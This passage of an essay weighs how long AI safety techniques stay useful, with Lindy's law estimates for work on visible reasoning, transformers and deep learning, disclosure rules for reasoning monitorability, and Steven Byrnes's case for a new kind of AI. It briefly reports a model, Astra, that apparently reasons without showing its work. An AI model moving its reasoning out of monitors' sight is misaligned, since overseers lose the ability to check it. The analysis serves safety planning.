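Lawmakers can update such a rule more easily than researchers can rebuild a tool. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold and classify individual models below it as risky. But rules can also be revoked before the technology changes much. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

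Europe's code of practice for AI companies also relies on visible reasoning. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers evaluate monitorability and report the results, and Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the code turns this recommendation into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Davies and Bearman suggest making such duties last by specifying what information companies should disclose and letting them choose the best available measurement each time. They would also give qualified outsiders access to a model's raw reasoning and relevant details of its architecture, so that somebody outside the company would know when reasoning had moved elsewhere.

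Disclosure does not prevent the decline, however. OpenAI's admission about Astra attracted a lot of criticism, and the company released the model anyway.

### Expected useful years

A simple calculation turns the odds for each technique into an expected useful life. Suppose a piece of safety work is useful only while its technique leads. For a technique of age *a*, adding up the Lindy's law chances of still leading, *a*/(*a* + *t*), over the next ten years gives the expected number of useful years:

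∫₀¹⁰ a/(a + t) dt = a × ln(1 + 10/a)

For the transformer, with *a* = 9, this is 9 × ln(2.11) = 6.7 years. The estimates for 2036 can replace Lindy's law. If a technique has probability *p* of losing its lead within ten years and the yearly risk is constant, the expected number of those years in which it keeps its lead is −10*p* / ln(1 − *p*). For the transformer, with *p* = 0.45, this is 4.5/0.598 = 7.5 years.

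| Work that needs | Age | Useful years out of ten, by Lindy's law | By the estimates for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | 2 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| The transformer | 9 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Deep learning | 16 | 7.8 | 9.2 |

By Lindy's law, work on visible reasoning has to be 2.2 times as useful per year as work on deep learning in general to be worth as much over the decade, but by the estimates for 2036 it has to be only 1.4 times as useful. Reading a model's reasoning may well have met that standard in 2025, when it was much better than watching actions alone. After the findings of late 2026, the figure of 6.5 years looks too high for monitoring, because it counts every year in which models write out reasoning, even if that reasoning is no use to a monitor.

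The calculation also leaves out several factors that can change the ranking or the size of the gaps. The first column of figures below repeats the Lindy's law result, and each of the others changes one assumption.

| Work that needs | Basic result | The work takes three years to finish | Only the years to 2030 count | Half the value survives replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
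| The transformer | 6.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| Deep learning | 7.8 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 8.9 |

Slow projects lose a larger share of their useful life when the technique they study is young. A three-year project on visible reasoning loses half its expected useful life before anyone can use the results, while one on deep learning loses about a third.

The third column of figures reflects the possibility that powerful systems arrive by 2030, which the Google DeepMind plan calls plausible. If safety work matters mainly in the next four years, the older techniques have less of an advantage, and a project that takes three years can help for only one. This supports the plan's preference for safeguards that can be put in place quickly.

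The last column assumes that half of the knowledge carries over. That figure is arbitrary, but the history of steering, probes and the tuned lens suggests that it is well above zero for interpretability. Carrying knowledge over narrows the gap between young and old techniques more than either of the other changes. It also gives researchers a reason to write up why a method works, since anyone who knows that the tuned lens depends on a running total can tell at once which new designs it will fit.

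### Preparing for a different kind of AI

These calculations assume that safety research loses only some years of usefulness when techniques change. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI might work if it learned as the brain does, thinks the loss could be nearly total. In two 2025 essays, he argued that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at figuring things out in nearly every field. He expects another kind of AI to become superintelligent, probably in 5 to 25 years. He guesses that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance assume that language models will become superintelligent through steady improvement.

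His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a fairly uniform learning system, built to a plan simple enough to fit in the genome. People invented farming and rockets without any change to that design. He concludes that a better learning method than today's must exist, though neuroscientists have not yet worked out what it is.

Byrnes also believes that once such a method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, and at most two calendar years. Learning from human preferences took five years to get from simulated robots to chatbots. If Byrnes is right, safety researchers won't have that long, so they have to prepare before the new method does anything impressive. He proposes studying the brain in the meantime, since it gives some idea of what the method will be like.

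Laws that cover AI models based on how much computation was used to train them would not help much either. Byrnes estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and he expects human-level AI of this kind to need a thousandth as many, or 2 × 10²². This is 1/500 of the European threshold and 1/5,000 of California's.

One reader who replied to Byrnes gave a 65% chance that, if human-level AI arrives before 2035, language models with reinforcement learning will have been the main route. Another pointed out that several rival architectures, such as Mamba and RWKV, had matched the transformer without clearly beating it. This suggests that scale matters more than the choice of architecture. But these networks might also perform alike because of a limit in deep learning as a whole, which would fit Byrnes's view just as well.

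Byrnes associates a different objection with the researcher Paul Christiano, that such a profitable method would not stay hidden until it suddenly worked. Byrnes concedes that such surprises are rare, and gives wheels on suitcases as an example of a simple idea that came late. The technologies in the count partly support the objection, because neural speech recognition and attention were both known years before they became dominant, although few people recognised that they would replace existing methods.

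The strongest argument for working on present systems is that they may build the next ones. If language models find the new method, or do much of the research on controlling it, people will need to know whether to trust their work. Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools, like programming libraries. He compared the missing method to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, to show that a simple answer can go unfound despite a large reward. That proof was found with AI in November 2026. The example still shows that a prize does not guarantee a quick solution, but it now counts against his low opinion of what AI can contribute.

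Present work might also carry over better than Byrnes fears. He expects the new kind of AI to learn from its own experience instead of imitating human text, which would remove much of what makes chatbots behave like people. But the programs that Christiano and his colleagues trained in 2017 also learned without imitating human text. They started from scratch and learned by trial and error, using people's choices between clips of the programs' behavior. The tasks were simple, and the experiments provide little evidence about a system that can deceive its judges, but they were closer to what Byrnes describes than any work on chatbots.

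Byrnes says that he could be wrong and does not want to discourage others from planning for language models that keep improving. Suppose each doubling of the number of people working on a problem adds the same amount of value, whichever kind of AI turns out to matter. Then the best share of researchers for each kind equals its probability. If the 15% chance that deep learning loses its lead by 2036 stands in for the chance that Byrnes is right, about 15% of safety researchers should prepare for a different kind of AI. By his count, fewer than 5% do.

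The stand-in is rough, because Byrnes's new method could arrive after 2036 or turn out to be another form of deep learning. The result also assumes that people can prepare for an unknown design as productively as they can study an existing one. If an hour spent on the unknown design is worth only a third as much, the best share for that work is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.85), or about 6%, which is close to what Byrnes says the field already does. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much anyone can learn about such a system before somebody builds it.
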